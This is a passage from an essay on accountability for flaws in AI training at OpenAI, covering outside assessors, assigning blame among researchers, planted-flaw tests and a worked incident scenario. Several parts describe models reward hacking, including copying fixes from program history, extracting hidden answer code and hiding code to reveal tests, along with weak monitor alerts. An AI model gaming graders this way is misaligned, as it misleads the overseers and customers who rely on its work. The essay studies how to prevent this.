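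OpenAI keeps much of the control over the assessments. Under the terms Transluce published, its staff have six weeks, and OpenAI approves which of them take part and decides on each request for more access. OpenAI can also ask for redactions of confidential information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. But Transluce takes no payment, can report which requests OpenAI refused, and gives its complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Reporting to the committee may do more than publication to hold people inside the company to account, provided that the committee acts on what it learns.

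Sam Altman promised in September that outside evaluators would have the same access as employees. Mowshowitz welcomed the four assessments but argued that they fell short of this, and Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees, who know the most about flawed tasks, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

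Assessors who are meant to hold researchers to account can also make them feel less responsible for safety. A researcher who hears that METR is reviewing the largest run may decide that METR will find anything she missed. Assessors could reduce this risk by telling researchers which tasks they have not opened.

### The attribution problem

Performance reviews could affect researchers more than the other arrangements, because they influence pay and promotion. Under its guidelines, OpenAI uses them to hold senior leaders to account. To use them fairly for other staff, a company would have to know who was responsible for a model's misbehavior, and it usually can't.

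The natural way to test whether one researcher's tasks made a model misbehave is to retrain it without them and see whether it still misbehaves. OpenAI wants its investigators to do experiments of this kind, according to 卜. But suppose two researchers each built a task that would have taught the model to cheat on its own. Whichever task investigators remove, the model still learns to cheat from the other, so they would clear both researchers.

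Checking whether the cheating stops when one researcher's work is removed can also assign too much blame. Researcher A's task might teach a model to search through a program's history, which is a useful skill, while researcher B's grader gives full marks for a correct fix without checking where it came from. Together, they teach the model to cheat by copying the fix from the history. Removing either the task or the grader would stop the cheating, so by this test, A and B are each fully to blame, even though A did nothing wrong.

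The Shapley value is a formula from economics for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Contributors are added one at a time, in every possible order, and each one's share is the average of what they add. In the first case, whoever comes first adds all the cheating and whoever comes second adds none, so A and B each get half the blame. They also get half each in the second case, which shows that the formula measures only influence and can't be used to identify who was careless. It is also impractical for a large model, because n researchers make 2ⁿ combinations to train on, or more than a million training runs for 20 researchers.

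Delay makes accountability even harder. A model may start to cheat on real work months after its training, when the people who built its tasks have moved to other projects or companies. By then it may have spread the habit to other models, since companies use models to write training data and grade other models. OpenAI's guidelines address part of this by calling for tamper-proof records of what models did in training, testing and internal use, according to 卜. They also call for a way to find everything that a misaligned model was later used for, according to ITHome. Such records can show which tasks rewarded cheating and who built them, but not whether those people were careless or unlucky.

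Luck plays a large part when each person builds only a few tasks. Suppose that 2% of a careful researcher's tasks and 6% of a careless one's have a serious flaw, and that each builds 20 tasks a year. Suppose also that the company traces one flaw in ten to the person who made it.

| | Careful researcher | Careless researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks with a serious flaw | 2% | 6% |
| Chance of building at least one flawed task in a year | 33% | 71% |
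| Chance that the company traces at least one to her | 4% | 11% |

If the company has 90 careful researchers and 10 careless ones, in an average year it will blame between three and four careful people and about one careless person. Three-quarters of those it punishes will have done their jobs well. Most of the careless ones will go unpunished, and everyone else will learn to avoid building the kinds of task that get people punished.

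Outcomes are a fairer way to judge the head of a run than to judge one researcher, because they are a very noisy measure of one researcher's care and a much better measure of the head's. If the run has 5,000 tasks and its researchers are careful, about 100 of the tasks will be flawed, and chance alone will rarely move that number by more than 20. If the researchers are careless, about 300 will be flawed, and the head can't blame that on bad luck. Real flaws tend to come in groups, because researchers copy each other's templates, so the numbers would vary more than this. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula leads to the same conclusion, since the best bonus is smaller when the measure is noisier.

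The obvious alternative is to judge researchers by what they did. Under the Senior Managers regime for British bankers, regulators similarly consider whether a manager took reasonable steps. A company could check whether a researcher had read fifty of the model's attempts at each of her tasks, and how quickly she fixed flaws others reported.

A researcher can satisfy a rule like this without taking care, by opening fifty attempts, scrolling to the end of each and ticking the box. Her manager then credits her for work she hasn't done, just as her grader does with the model. Answers to Microsoft's security question were at least as easy to fake. The form also tends to gain a line after every incident, until filling it in takes up the time that researchers should spend reading.

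A better test would be for the company to secretly plant 20 broken tasks among those each researcher reviews in a year and count how many she catches. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 90% of them and a careless one 60%. With a pass mark of 15, about 1% of careful reviewers and 87% of careless ones would fail. This would identify careless reviewers far more accurately than assigning blame after a disaster, and a reviewer could pass only by finding flaws.

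Testing researchers with planted flaws also has drawbacks. Whoever plants the flaws has to remove them before training, or the model will learn from them. Planted flaws will also resemble the ones the company already knows about, so a researcher could do well on the test and still miss a new kind of flaw. And some people will resent a company that tries to catch them out, which could make them less willing to report problems in their own work.

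### One flawed task from design to incident

The bug-fixing task shows how these arrangements would work together. The cheating in it is realistic. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer to one task. In others it hid code in its early submissions that revealed what the tests were. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It could see that the model cheated, but someone outside the company can't easily tell which training tasks, if any, had taught it to. (OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report.)

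Suppose the researcher builds her task from a template that 40 of the run's 5,000 tasks share, and all 40 leave the later history in the model's copy of the program. At first, the model looks up the answer in one attempt out of ten. If the researcher reads 10 attempts, she has a 65% chance of seeing this at least once, and if she reads 50, the chance is 99.5%. Under a rule that she must read 50, she would therefore almost certainly see the problem, as long as she really reads them.

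If she misses the flaw or leaves it alone, an automated check may catch it while the team is preparing the safety case. The check should return the task to her and list the other tasks that use the same template, because their designers need to fix the same flaw. The person responsible for the dissent report may also find it. If he examines 100 of the 5,000 tasks at random and recognizes the flaw whenever he sees it, he has about a 55% chance of finding at least one of the 40 tasks that use the template. Removing the template at this point takes those 40 tasks out of the run and requires no veto.

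Suppose he misses it too. The senior leaders read a well-argued safety case and approve the run. As training goes on, the model looks up the answer more and more often, because that earns full marks. A monitor might notice and raise an alert. The head of the run now has to acknowledge the alert before the deadline or the run will pause automatically, but acknowledging it takes only a click. Whether he then sends someone to look at the tasks depends on how much he has to lose if the model turns out to be cheating.

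Six months after release, customers find that the model copies answers and presents them as its own work. Investigators find the 40 tasks in the records and repeat part of the training without them. This reduces the cheating rate on their test problems from 30% to 12%, so the template accounts for 60% of the cheating. The rest has other causes, perhaps several other graders that nobody has identified.

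The head of the run is accountable for the whole 30%, including the part that nobody can explain, because he chose to train on these tasks and could have asked how many attempts his researchers had read. If he had asked, acted on the answers and dealt with the alert properly, that should count in his favor, but he would still have to explain the model's behavior.

The researcher's responsibility depends on what she knew and did. If she read her 50 attempts and none of them showed the trick, she has done nothing wrong, even though her task helped cause the incident. If she never read them, she should answer for that. So should any designers of the other 39 tasks who didn't read theirs, whether or not their tasks made a difference. If she saw the model look up the fix and said nothing because the safety team had monitors, she should answer for keeping quiet. If she reported it and her manager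 told her to train on the task anyway, the manager should answer for it.
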